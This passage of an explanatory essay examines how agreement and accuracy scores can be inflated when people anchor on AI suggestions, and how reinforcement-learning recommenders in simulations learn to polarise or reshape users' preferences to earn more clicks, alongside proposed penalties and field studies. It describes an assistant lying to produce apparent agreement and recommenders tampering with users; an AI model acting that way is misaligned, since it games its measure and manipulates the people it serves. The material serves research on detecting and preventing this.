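The condition for agreement is symmetric, like the score in the ten-question example, so it doesn't specify which agent should change its beliefs. The distance between two agents' priors is also symmetric. It is the smallest total change in beliefs that would give them a common prior. Suppose a person puts the chance that a client is calm at 80% and the assistant puts it at 30%. The total change is the same whether the person moves to 30%, the assistant moves to 80%, or they meet anywhere in between.

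The assumption that everyone reasons well and reports honestly protects the person. Suppose the assistant speaks first in the email example and truthfully says 0.2. A rational user would infer that the price is out of date, combine this with knowing that the client is calm, and answer 0.4, but a deferential user would just accept 0.2. The assistant and the deferential user would then agree exactly after one message, which meets the condition, but the assistant would never learn that the client is calm, and both would have the wrong number.

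If the assistant instead lies, replying 1.0 after the user has said 0.7, the user moves to 1.0 while the assistant privately expects 0.4. The formal condition fails because it compares what the two really expect, but a score based on their stated answers would show perfect agreement.

Aaronson anticipated the general point by noting that two agents who ignored all their evidence and always answered one half would agree before saying anything, so agreement is interesting only if both have made a "good-faith effort" to reason properly. Nayebi writes that practical settings, including ones where agents misreport strategically, can only be harder than the ideal one. This is reasonable for agreement based on evidence but not true of matching answers, which the deferential user produced in one message when honest reasoning would have taken two. The lower limits apply to agents who update rationally,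 so they don't rule out this shortcut. If anything, the difficulty of reaching honest agreement gives a system that developers reward for agreement more incentive to take the shortcut.

Nayebi uses the framework to study how hard alignment is, and does not propose it as a reward. But the paper does map it onto current training methods, treating people's ratings and comparisons as the messages. In that setting, a developer would have to check for honesty and good reasoning.

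### Methods and ends

Nayebi's definition does not assign the objective *f* to any one party. The user and the assistant disagreed about the client and the price, but they used the same table of values. Li and Song's two networks also shared one reward. Mutual adaptation looks harmless in both cases because the goals were fixed in advance, so the parties could change only their methods, their vocabulary or their beliefs about the facts.

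Most of the case for asking people to adapt concerns changes of this kind, which leave their goals the same. The Go experts still wanted to win, and the user who learns to write better requests still wants the same report by Friday. A person who adapts in this way gets more of what they wanted at the start, so a score based on their initial goals would also rise. By their original standard, the customer in the shopping case would gain from learning to search the app more efficiently, but not from learning to love clearance goods.

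Shen and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish between the two, since people's "cognitive and behavioral adaptations" could include either kind. Elsewhere they write that using AI changes how people think and behave, and through this their values. That is a good reason to keep asking people what they want, but their new answers aren't necessarily better than their old ones.

A developer could apply the distinction to Li and Song's score by fixing the person's destination before the game starts and training only on the safety and efficiency parts. The developer could still use predictability, steerability and compatibility to find out why a team works badly, but training would not reward the system for raising them.

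Real goals are harder to identify than a square on a grid, because most ends are also means to something else. The customer might be avoiding impulse purchases to save for a holiday. If the app showed that buying next year's decorations in January really does cut the annual bill, the customer could drop the rule and still be saving for the holiday. The purchases would look the same if the customer had given up on the holiday too. To tell the two cases apart, someone would need to have asked about the holiday as well as the shopping before the app made its first suggestion.

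## Ratings and labels that move toward the machine's suggestion

Asking people for their own judgment first matters even for a star rating. A film site may predict how much a user will like a film, show the prediction, ask for a rating, and then score its predictions by how close they came to the ratings. This is one of the simplest agreement scores, since it compares one number from the machine with one from the person. But the person has already seen the machine's number, and people's judgments tend to move toward a number they have just seen. Psychologists call this anchoring, and researchers found it in film ratings about two decades before they measured it in work with language models.

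### Films, television and jokes

Cosley, Lam and colleagues ran three experiments on MovieLens, a film recommendation site at the University of Minnesota, and published them as *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003). In one, users rated films they had rated before. About 60% of the new ratings were consistent with the old ones, according to a university lecture by Sami, *Explanations and Interface Variations* (2009). Consistency rose when the site displayed an accurate "prediction". When the researchers randomly raised or lowered the prediction, ratings tended to follow it. Some users switched from a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse, according to innovations-report's press release on the study, *Good ratings gone bad*. In another experiment, users rated films for the first time, and their ratings leaned toward the displayed prediction whether or not the researchers had skewed it. Users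 noticed that something was wrong, and were less satisfied with the site when its predictions were inaccurate.

These users were remembering films, so the number may just have filled a gap in their memory. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether anchoring also affects people who have just watched something. They had presented three such experiments two years earlier in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*.

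In the first of the three, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and immediately rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers showed most of them a made-up number, either 1.5 or 4.5, and presented it as a recommender system's prediction of their rating. They also varied when viewers saw the number, and told one group that the system was at an early stage and its prediction was tentative.

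| When viewers saw the number | Mean rating after seeing 1.5 | Mean rating after seeing 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, from a "tentative" system | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

Viewers who saw no number gave an average of 3.22. The timing made no significant difference, and the gap for the tentative system was small enough to be due to chance.

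The second experiment used a working recommender system and 197 new participants. They saw the system's real prediction, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 points, or no prediction. Ratings averaged 0.40 points above the real prediction when the displayed prediction was raised, and 0.12 points below it when the displayed prediction was lowered. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved an average of 0.35 points for each point the researchers changed the prediction.

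Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, looked for a display that would prevent this. Graphical displays reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The gap between high and low predictions ranges from 0.45 to 0.80 points across the seven displays listed in an appendix, *Reducing Recommender System Biases*.

### How anchoring improves a score

Suppose a viewer would rate a film 3 if left alone. The site predicts 4, the viewer sees this, and the viewer gives the film 3.4. The measured error is 0.6, when it would have been 1 without the display. The model is unchanged and its prediction is as wrong as before. If people always move a fraction *k* of the way toward the number they see, then:

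$$\text{measured error} = (1-k) \times |\text{shown prediction} - \text{true rating}|$$

In the example, *k* is 0.4. This shrinks every error by 40%, so a model that predicts 3 still beats one that predicts 4, provided the developer tests each model on users who saw that model's predictions. The ranking can go wrong when a developer tests a new model on old ratings. If the new model predicts 2.5 for this film, it misses the true rating by 0.5, half the old model's error. But it misses the recorded rating of 3.4 by 0.9, while the old model misses it by only 0.6, so the developer keeps the worse model.

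Retraining on the recorded ratings corrects the error slowly. If the model learns to predict 3.4 and the site shows that prediction to viewers with the same taste, they will answer 3.16, and after another round they will answer 3.06. According to the press release, recommender systems will similarly take longer to correct themselves than people had expected. In the example, the predictions return to 3 only because the viewers' taste stays at 3. If the displayed rating had changed their actual taste to 3.4, a model that predicted 3.4 would have no error to correct.

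The effect of honest predictions may be smaller than this example suggests. The published averages and spreads from the second television experiment imply that the typical (root-mean-square) gap between a rating and the system's real prediction was 0.97 when viewers saw the prediction and 0.95 when they didn't. For jokes, the gap was 0.99 with the prediction and 1.07 without it. If people had moved 35% of the way toward every prediction, the gap for jokes would have fallen to about 0.70. Perhaps people rate somewhat higher after seeing a high number and somewhat lower after seeing a low one, however far the number is from their own view. Anchoring would then distort ratings without bringing them much closer to an honest prediction.

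### Annotators who see a model's labels

With language models, the improvement in the score can be large. Researchers often test a model by comparing its labels for texts with those of human annotators, and some save work by asking the annotators to review the model's labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the effect of this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", and a label counted if at least three of an excerpt's five annotators chose it.

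Some annotators worked alone. Others saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text after the excerpt, with or without a note that they came from AI, or found them already highlighted. A majority of annotators endorsed 40% of GPT-4's labels in the group that worked alone, and 81 to 87% in the groups that saw the labels, including the group told they came from AI. The share of labels endorsed by all five annotators was 8% when they worked alone and 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

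The assisted labels also described the conversations differently. Annotators working alone found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19. A health official who read the assisted labels might decide to publish more statistics, while one who read the unassisted labels probably wouldn't.

Schroeder and colleagues then graded the models against the human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against annotators who had worked alone and 0.79 against annotators who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both tests. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, also kept the same labels, and its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators had seen its suggestions.

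Both models are now old, and a model that agreed with people more often from the start would have less room for its score to rise. Schroeder and colleagues also leave open whether experts would be as easily influenced as crowdworkers.

The assisted labels were not necessarily worse, since people miss things when they have 20 labels to keep in mind. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling in several languages, annotators overlooked "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which a model then correctly labelled as a sign of a vegetarian speaker. But F1 rises whether annotators accept good or bad suggestions, so the higher score is not evidence that the suggestions were good.

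An independent answer key can help show whether people become more accurate when they move toward an AI's suggestion. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants diagnosed cases in one session without AI and in another with it. In the AI session, the researchers recorded each decision before revealing the AI's output. Accuracy was 60.4% without AI, 60.4% in the AI session before the reveal, and 65.3% with the AI's help, so the improvement came from seeing the output. On the 27 cases that were unambiguous by a separate radiologist standard, accuracy was 78.4% without AI and 80.8% with it. Following the AI seems to have helped a little, which the participants' agreement with it could not have shown.

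There is also some evidence against a strong pull. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), which describes a hate-speech dataset, measures agreement between annotators on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.59 with hints from a model and 0.57 without, and the paper concludes that the hints had a negligible effect. A strong pull should have raised agreement, as it did for the New York excerpts. But annotators' labels can move toward a model's while their agreement with each other stays the same. The people who labelled without hints were also the project's original annotators, and may already have picked up the model's standard for what counts as hateful.

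That would be a case of criteria drift, in which evaluators' standards change as they look at outputs. Schroeder and colleagues raise a similar concern about the label "health education and support". GPT-4 scored only 0.20 on it against annotators who had worked alone, and they suggest that GPT-4 may have understood the label differently. If so, the assisted labels are closer to GPT-4's concept than to the annotators' own.

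### When the score decides which system to use

*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, uses human-reviewed labels to choose between automated judges, which are language models that grade other systems' answers. Reviewers see candidate labels from one such judge while they build a reference set, and only judges that agree with that set closely enough count toward the final automated score. To discourage reviewers from approving labels by reflex, the system makes them select each label from the full list of options. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators also had to select labels themselves when the suggestions appeared as text, but they still mostly followed the suggestions. A judge could therefore pass partly because reviewers had seen its labels, or those of a similar model.

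The researchers chose what to display in all of these experiments, so the results don't show whether training would lead a system to influence people this way. Training may not be needed, because showing people a prediction is enough to pull their answers toward it. But choosing between interfaces could strengthen the pull. A developer who compared several and kept the one with the best measured accuracy would tend to favour pre-highlighted labels and predictions introduced with confidence.

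### Did the preference change, or only the answer?

The viewer who gives the film 3.4 may like it more than they otherwise would, or may like it no more but choose a higher number. If only the rating changed, the score overstates how well the model predicts what people like. If the viewer's preference changed, the score accurately reflects their current taste, but part of the match exists because the display changed that taste.

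The television experiment suggests that the number affects the rating viewers give. A number they saw after the episode had about the same effect as one they saw beforehand, even though it can't have changed how much they laughed during the episode. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that anchoring probably acts while people are forming their response. Their 2019 paper attributes part of the effect to the prediction and the rating using the same scale, which also suggests that the number affects the response.

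But viewers largely ignored the tentative system, so they weren't simply copying a number. They may have taken a confident prediction as information about the show or their own taste. The 2019 paper also cites evidence that recommendations influence economic behaviour, which is harder to explain as an effect of how people fill in rating forms.

To help separate the two, researchers could ask viewers to rate the episode again a few weeks later, with no prediction on the screen. If the gap between the 1.5 and 4.5 groups had disappeared, probably only the answer had changed. If it remained, the preference might have changed, or viewers might be remembering the rating they gave. To rule out memory, the researchers could offer everyone a choice between another episode of the same show and something else, and see which group chose the show more often. Both tests need a control group that never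 saw a prediction.

A label such as "this excerpt is about trust" is a judgement about a text rather than a preference, so the question is slightly different for labels. Researchers could test for criteria drift by asking annotators who have seen the model's suggestions to label new excerpts without them. If their labels are still closer to the model's than those of people who have never seen its output, the annotators' standards have probably changed.

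### Asking before showing

As with the ten questions and the shopping app, the basic fix is to record people's judgements before showing them any output, and to score the model against those judgements. *WhoSaidIt* reveals the model's labels only after annotators have made their initial judgements. The annotators can then correct their oversights, and the researchers have both versions.

This doesn't fully protect against criteria drift. An annotator who sees the model's answer after every excerpt has seen 499 of its answers before judging the 500th. So a developer also needs an unexposed panel, a randomly chosen group of annotators who never see the model's output. If the panel's labels differ systematically from the other annotators' first judgements, those annotators' standards have probably drifted.

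Such a panel has to be paid, and its members work without whatever help the model could have given them. But showing suggestions may save less than it seems to. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt alone and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, though they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions did report more confidence in their work.

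On a consumer site, the main difficulty is getting people to answer. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that members ignored 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts. Members gave 26,020 guesses, but only 551, from 277 people, could be compared with a rating given at least a day later. People who answer such prompts and then rate the film may also differ from everyone else.

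The few guesses members gave had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained. MovieLens normally displays its predictions next to films, so anchoring should, if anything, have raised the correlation for its predictions.

A person's own guess could also act as an anchor if they later stick to it. Chen and colleagues checked this using 238 guesses about films that members had reported as unseen but had actually rated at least a month earlier. The guesses could not have influenced those earlier ratings, and the correlation between the two was still 0.67.

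A site could avoid the extra question by hiding its predictions from a random group of users, who would rate films as usual. But without predictions to help them choose, these users would watch different films, so their ratings would differ for reasons other than anchoring.

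## Simulated recommenders that change what users want

In the rating and labelling experiments, researchers decided what people would see. A developer can instead train a program to make that decision. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a reward after each one, and adjusts how it chooses actions to raise the total reward over a sequence of steps. It can therefore learn to take actions that bring a low reward now but higher rewards later. A recommender rewarded for each click can increase its later rewards by changing what the user wants.

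*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that Pinterest now uses to increase long-term engagement and bring users back. One of them counts new uses of the site beyond a user's established interests. The system might earn that reward when a user finds something they would always have liked, or when they acquire a new taste.

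Researchers have mostly used simulated users, because it would be hard to justify training a recommender on real people to see whether it polarises them politically.

### Polarise first, please later

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender that shows each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender earns one point per click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one.

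Kasirzadeh and Evans also wrote a rule for how users change. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, they tend to become more likely to click left-wing articles, and right-wing users who see left-wing articles tend to become more likely to click right-wing ones. They based this rule on social media research that found exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

Suppose each right-wing article multiplied the user's left-wing click rate by 1.1. (In the simulation the multiplier was random.) Thirty left-wing articles would earn 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing articles at the start would earn only 0.7 clicks, but they would raise the left-wing click rate to 75%, the maximum in the simulation. The other 23 articles, all left-wing, would then earn 17.25 clicks, for a total of almost 18.

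The recommender had to learn this itself using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. Its only information was how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. It then showed mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mainly left-wing ones in the second half. For right-wing users, it learned the same strategy with left and right swapped. The rule had no effect on centrists, and the recommender mostly showed them what they already liked. The strategy also generalized to users whose starting opinions had not appeared in training.

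Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They define a policy as exploiting user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This gives a precise test for the third of the four questions, whether optimisation finds the shift unprompted, but the test requires training a policy in that second world too.

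For comparison, they tried a crude policy that recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned a similar reward, yet repeated training kept arriving at the tampering strategy. So a developer could apparently have had most of the clicks without the tampering. (The crude policy wasn't innocent either, since about three of its ten random articles would come from the opposing side.)

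They chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best available policy. Large platforms use versions based on neural networks, which have no such guarantee and might not learn to change what users want.

### Users on a circle

Carroll and colleagues ran the 2022 simulations that Russell cited to the Senate. They wanted to produce the problem in simulation and find out whether a company could detect it before releasing a recommender and remove it through training.

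Their users' preferences are directions on a circle, and so are the items. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the two: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Carroll and colleagues call this value engagement. At each step the recommender offers a mix of items and the user picks one:

$$P(\text{user picks } x) \propto P(x \text{ in the mix}) \times e^{\beta\, x \cdot u}$$

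Here *x*·*u* is the engagement value of item *x* for a user with preference *u*, and β measures how decisively the user chooses. At β = 0, the user's choice depends only on how common each item is in the mix. At high β, they nearly always choose an item close to their taste.

The rule for changing preferences comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose what to want. The simulated users expect future offers to look like the most common items in the latest one. Like Elster's fox, but in small steps, they then tend to move toward preferences that those offers would satisfy, with a weight of 0.9 on their present preference and 0.1 on the possible new one.

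Carroll and colleagues then gave the recommender an incentive to change users' preferences by deliberately building in the predictable users Russell described. Users' preferences start around 130 degrees. Users choose more decisively if their preferences are near 80 degrees, and even more decisively near 270, so a recommender can please them most reliably near 270.

A recommender trained with reinforcement learning for long-term engagement moved users far from where they started and gathered them around the spot that produced the most engagement. A version that considered only the next click pushed them the same way, but much less. When a recommender offered items at random, most users drifted toward 80 degrees, almost the opposite side of the circle.

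### The same items, scored three times

Carroll and colleagues scored the items users picked under each policy against three sets of preferences. The first is what users want at the time, after the recommender has influenced them. The second is what they wanted at the start. The third is what they would have wanted by then under the random recommender. This third set is used to estimate natural shift, the change that would have happened without the system.

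The results below are for policies that trained directly on the simulated users, with scores calculated from the users' true preferences:

| Preferences used for scoring | Short-term | Long-term | Short-term with penalty | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under the random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
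| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

A developer who asked users only what they want now would release the unpenalized long-term policy, because its score of 7.49 is the highest in the first row. Judged by the preferences users started with, in the second row, the same items score −0.08, about the same as items at right angles to users' tastes. The entire 7.49 therefore depends on users having changed. The policy's score in the third row is lower still, and it ranks last in both the second and third rows.

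The second row uses the remedy from the shopping case, scoring against people's initial goals. The third row corrects this method because these users' preferences change even when nobody steers them, and a score based only on their initial preferences would penalize a recommender for following those changes.

The short-term policy shows how much of the problem comes from planning. It never accepts a worse result now for a better one later, so any shift it causes in what users want is a by-product of optimizing for the next click. It still scores only 1.99 on initial preferences, when 6.21 was possible.

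### How the penalty works

The penalty charges the recommender for the gap between how much users like the items now and how much they would have liked them under each of the other two sets of preferences. With a weight of one third on each gap, the reward at one step is:

$$r_{\text{current}} - \tfrac{1}{3}(r_{\text{current}} - r_{\text{initial}}) - \tfrac{1}{3}(r_{\text{current}} - r_{\text{random}}) = \tfrac{1}{3}(r_{\text{current}} + r_{\text{initial}} + r_{\text{random}})$$

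Carroll and colleagues weighted the three scores equally, so the penalised policies were trained to maximise the sum in the bottom row of the table, up to a constant factor. One of them has the highest sum, as expected, so this result is not evidence that the sum is a good measure of what users need. The separate rows are more informative, as are the paper's plots, in which users of the penalised long-term policy stay closer to their initial and natural preferences.

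The penalty discourages shifting what people want but doesn't rule it out. Switching from the penalised long-term policy to the unpenalised one gains 2.21 points on current preferences but loses 6.29 and 5.66 on the other two, which is a net loss. A shift that gained 3 points and lost 1 on each of the others would still be a net gain.

The loss of engagement is about 30% when measured by users' current preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe this as slight, but a company would notice it. Part of the loss, however, is engagement that the recommender had created by changing what users wanted.

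Oddly, the penalised policy in the last column scores higher on initial preferences (6.21) than on current ones (5.28), so its users' tastes have changed somewhat and the recommender is still serving the old ones. Carroll and colleagues say that they would not want a system that actively keeps preferences static, and that combining several scores is a way to avoid relying on any one of them.

### Working from clicks alone

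Because companies can't look up their users' true preferences, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a model could recover them from ordinary records of what users saw and picked.

The researchers generated 10,000 ten-step histories under a mixture of older recommenders and trained a neural network on three quarters of them. Given a user's history, the network estimates how likely each possible preference is. The choice formula turns this estimate into a prediction of the user's next pick, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the picks in the data. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it make an offer, drew a simulated pick from the network, added both to the history, and repeated the process. A related network works backwards to estimate what a user wanted at the start.

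On histories it had not seen, the network did almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules. It was also good enough to train a recommender on. A penalised recommender trained only on the network's simulated users got a sum of 15.52 when the researchers tested it on the "real" users, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised one.

However, the estimates overrated the worst policy. For the long-term recommender without the penalty, the network estimated a score of 1.28 on initial preferences, when the true score was −0.08, and 2.05 against the random recommender, when the true score was −1.09. The estimates still ranked the policies in the right order, but a company that relied on them would have thought this policy only mediocre. Perhaps the network's training data included too few users whom a recommender had influenced that strongly.

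The method also has to assume the choice formula. Someone who picks cat videos 60% of the time may like them mildly and choose carefully, or love them and click carelessly, and the clicks would look the same. The estimates held up when the formula was moderately wrong but got worse when it was more inaccurate. A wrong formula also predicts clicks less well, so a company would get some warning.

### Leaving preferences out of the calculation

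Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a different repair in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberate action on it can easily do harm, as with a person's political beliefs. Since nobody can say how much reward the right beliefs should earn, they try to ensure that the system gains nothing by changing a person's beliefs.

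A causal influence diagram, the kind of diagram Everitt and colleagues used to look for incentives, can show how a recommender affects clicks. One path runs straight from the recommendation to the click. Another runs from the recommendation to the user's preferences and then to later clicks, which creates the incentive to change preferences. Nobody can stop recommendations from influencing preferences, but a developer can leave the second path out of the reward calculation.

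A path-specific objective does this by asking what an action would achieve if the delicate part behaved as though the system had done something else:

$$\text{score}(a) = \text{expected reward if the system does } a \text{ while } Z = Z_{\bar{a}}$$

*Z* is the delicate part, and *Z* with the subscript *ā* is how that part would have developed under a default action *ā*. Everything else responds to the real action *a*.

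For instance, suppose one video would get 4 clicks this week and leave the user with a craving that brings 6 more next week. Another would get 5 clicks and leave no craving. Ordinary long-term training counts all the clicks, so the first video scores higher, 10 to 5. The path-specific objective leaves out the clicks caused by the craving, so the second scores higher, 5 to 4.

The developer has to specify how *Z* behaves by default. The simplest choice is to hold it at its present value. The developer could also write a rule for how it usually develops, or simulate what would have happened under a trusted policy. Farquhar and colleagues consider simulation the most principled option, and Carroll and colleagues' random recommender is an example of a trusted policy.

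### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a machine that must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point, because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the machine arrives. The short route earns 10 points, but a person standing beside a river is blocking it. The machine can push the person into the river, which earns no points in itself but clears the path.

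Ordinary training produces a machine that barges and then takes the short way, for 10 points. If we instead treat the person's position as the delicate part, we calculate the score as if the person always stayed on the path. Barging then no longer helps, because the short way still counts as blocked, and the best action left is to take the long way, for 1 point.

If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the calculation starts from the new position, and the machine takes the short way. It gets no points for helping the person out of the water. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a clumsy version that acted at random 10% of the time and so occasionally knocked the person in. They then scored all the machines with a fuller reward that subtracts 11 points for barging. The ordinary machine got −1, the path-specific one got 1, and the clumsy path-specific one got 0.9.

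In such a simple case, the designer could use the fuller reward from the start. Path-specific objectives are for cases such as preferences, where nobody knows what the penalty should be. The example also shows that these objectives don't forbid change. A recommender with such an objective could follow a user's new interest in gardening, whatever caused it, but would have no reason to create that interest.

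### Less drift, but still some

Farquhar and colleagues ran a test in a simulation borrowed from Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click on what they get come back more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever they see. The recommenders learn from clicks, and the best scorers are copied as in Krueger and colleagues' first test. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but their return visits as acceptable to influence, since earning loyalty through good service is fine. To choose which recommenders to copy, they then calculated scores as if users' interests had followed a default course.

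They tried all three kinds of default, and over 100 runs, each slowed the change in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Return visits changed about as much as before. The default based on a random recommender did slightly better than the other two. Krueger and colleagues' remedy was to keep moving recommenders between groups of users, so that a recommender is less likely to benefit from users it has changed. This looked better at first but led to more drift later, as those recommenders became more accurate.

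None of this stopped the drift. Even random recommendations changed the simulated users' interests, because these users grow fonder of anything they see. An accurate recommender shows them the same topic repeatedly, which changes their interests faster, whether or not it has an incentive to change them.

Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that it rarely goes wrong unless something is trying to make it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people withstand influence from many directions. But they also describe a case in which the content a user finds most interesting would happen to radicalise them. A path-specific recommender would pick that content because it is interesting,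 and would still radicalise the user. Carroll and colleagues' penalty is more likely to catch this, since it applies to results whatever the reason for them.

Choosing what counts as delicate is a moral decision, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, and the recommender can change anything the developer leaves off the list to serve its objective. If the list includes a user's interests but not their loneliness, the recommender can still gain by making them lonely.

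The default behaviour is also hard to supply. No experiment can measure the quantity the objective needs over more than one step, because it would require a user who responds to a recommendation in every way except by changing their preferences. Developers have to calculate it from a model and trust the model. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related objection to scoring recommendations with a fixed model of a user's tastes. If someone becomes interested in politics on their own, a system with an outdated model will keep showing them very little political content.

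### Who decided how preferences move?

The simulations make different assumptions about how people respond to what they see. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a left-wing user who sees right-wing articles moves further left. In the one that Farquhar and colleagues borrowed, users come to like what they see, so the same articles would move that user to the right. A recommender that had learned to tamper with users' preferences in the first simulation would therefore push them in the opposite direction from the one it intended in the second.

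*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) simulates several effects from psychology. Users' preferences moved in circles when they came to like what was familiar, and swung back and forth when they responded to rewards, as in conditioning. Adding a tendency to get used to things pulled preferences back toward where they began. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) studies how to recommend without changing people. Its users agree more with items that fit their views and reject those that don't, according to a review by Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024).

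Lankireddy and colleagues also analysed a recommender that assumes tastes never change and so can't plan to change them. Its users' preferences still move toward what it recommends. The more it relies on what it already knows about users, and the less it experiments, the more it can polarise them. Like the drift that Farquhar and colleagues could not remove, this effect does not come from an incentive to change users.

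The simulations show that if people change in a certain way, and changing them increases clicks, then ordinary training for clicks can produce a recommender that changes them, even if nobody designs it to. Each simulation assumed that people do change that way. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the recommender would act on its incentive, and that real settings may not have that property.

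### Evidence from real users

The random recommender, at least, has now been tried on real users. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian video platform that replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million users with randomly chosen posts, while 6 million others kept the usual algorithm. Over a month, users with random feeds saw 27% fewer "toxic" posts, meaning abusive political posts aimed mainly at Muslims, but were 18% more likely to share the ones they did see. In a survey afterwards, the two groups' political attitudes were indistinguishable, and the survey was precise enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points.

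Kalra concludes that users have largely fixed tastes and seek out what the algorithm no longer shows them. This counts against the idea that a feed can greatly change people's tastes within weeks. It is weaker evidence on whether years of personalised feeds had already shaped those tastes, because users had been on the platform before the experiment began. Removing the algorithm would reveal its earlier influence only if that influence wore off within a month.

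The experiment also casts doubt on using random recommendations to represent no influence. Users with random feeds spent 35% less time on the platform, and those most affected reported spending more time on other apps. Their preferences a month later would partly reflect those other apps. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users, by contrast, had to pick an item from every set they were offered and could never leave.

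Clicks can also rise for a long time without any change in taste. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to get people to go to bed by showing them videos of celebrities telling them to sleep between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had shown these users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it, and the campaign supplied the missing data. But they infer those tastes from viewing records, which could look similar if people had acquired a liking for celebrities during the campaign.

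In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) analysed the longest record, Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018, using a measure called Barrier-to-Exit. For each category, it adds up the middling ratings a user gives between a point of unusually high interest and one of unusually low interest, weighting each rating by how well the book fits the category. A larger total suggests that the user had to do more to signal a change of taste. After adjusting for user activity, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the two decades.

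Rystrøm cautions that this is not a "smoking gun" for manipulation. The measure covers only about 50,000 very active users out of some 15 million, and public ratings are a small part of what Amazon's recommender uses. The study also had no comparison group, and much else about Amazon, its books and its customers changed in those twenty years.

Recommendations can change what people choose without changing their preferences. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) cites a field experiment on MovieLens in which recommendations changed users' beliefs about films, and those beliefs predicted what they later watched. Researchers can't tell from a log of clicks or viewings whether someone has learned about a film or their taste has changed. To tell the difference, they need to assign feeds at random and ask people what they think before and after.

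## The field experiment on X's feed

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The "For you" tab used an algorithm to reorder those posts, hide some of them and add posts from other accounts. Researchers could therefore run an experiment on a real recommender without the company's help, by paying people to stay on one tab or the other. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, with 4,965 active users in the United States for an average of seven weeks.

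Before the experiment, 76% of these users were on the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% were on the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before. This let them study the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

In the final survey, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, as they had agreed to do. Among those who also ran a browser extension that recorded their feed, 89% were on the right one. About a fifth of the people who began the study dropped out, at almost the same rate in both groups. Dropping out was slightly more common among people who had to change feeds, but Gauthier and colleagues recalculated the results to allow for this and concluded that the difference did not explain their findings.

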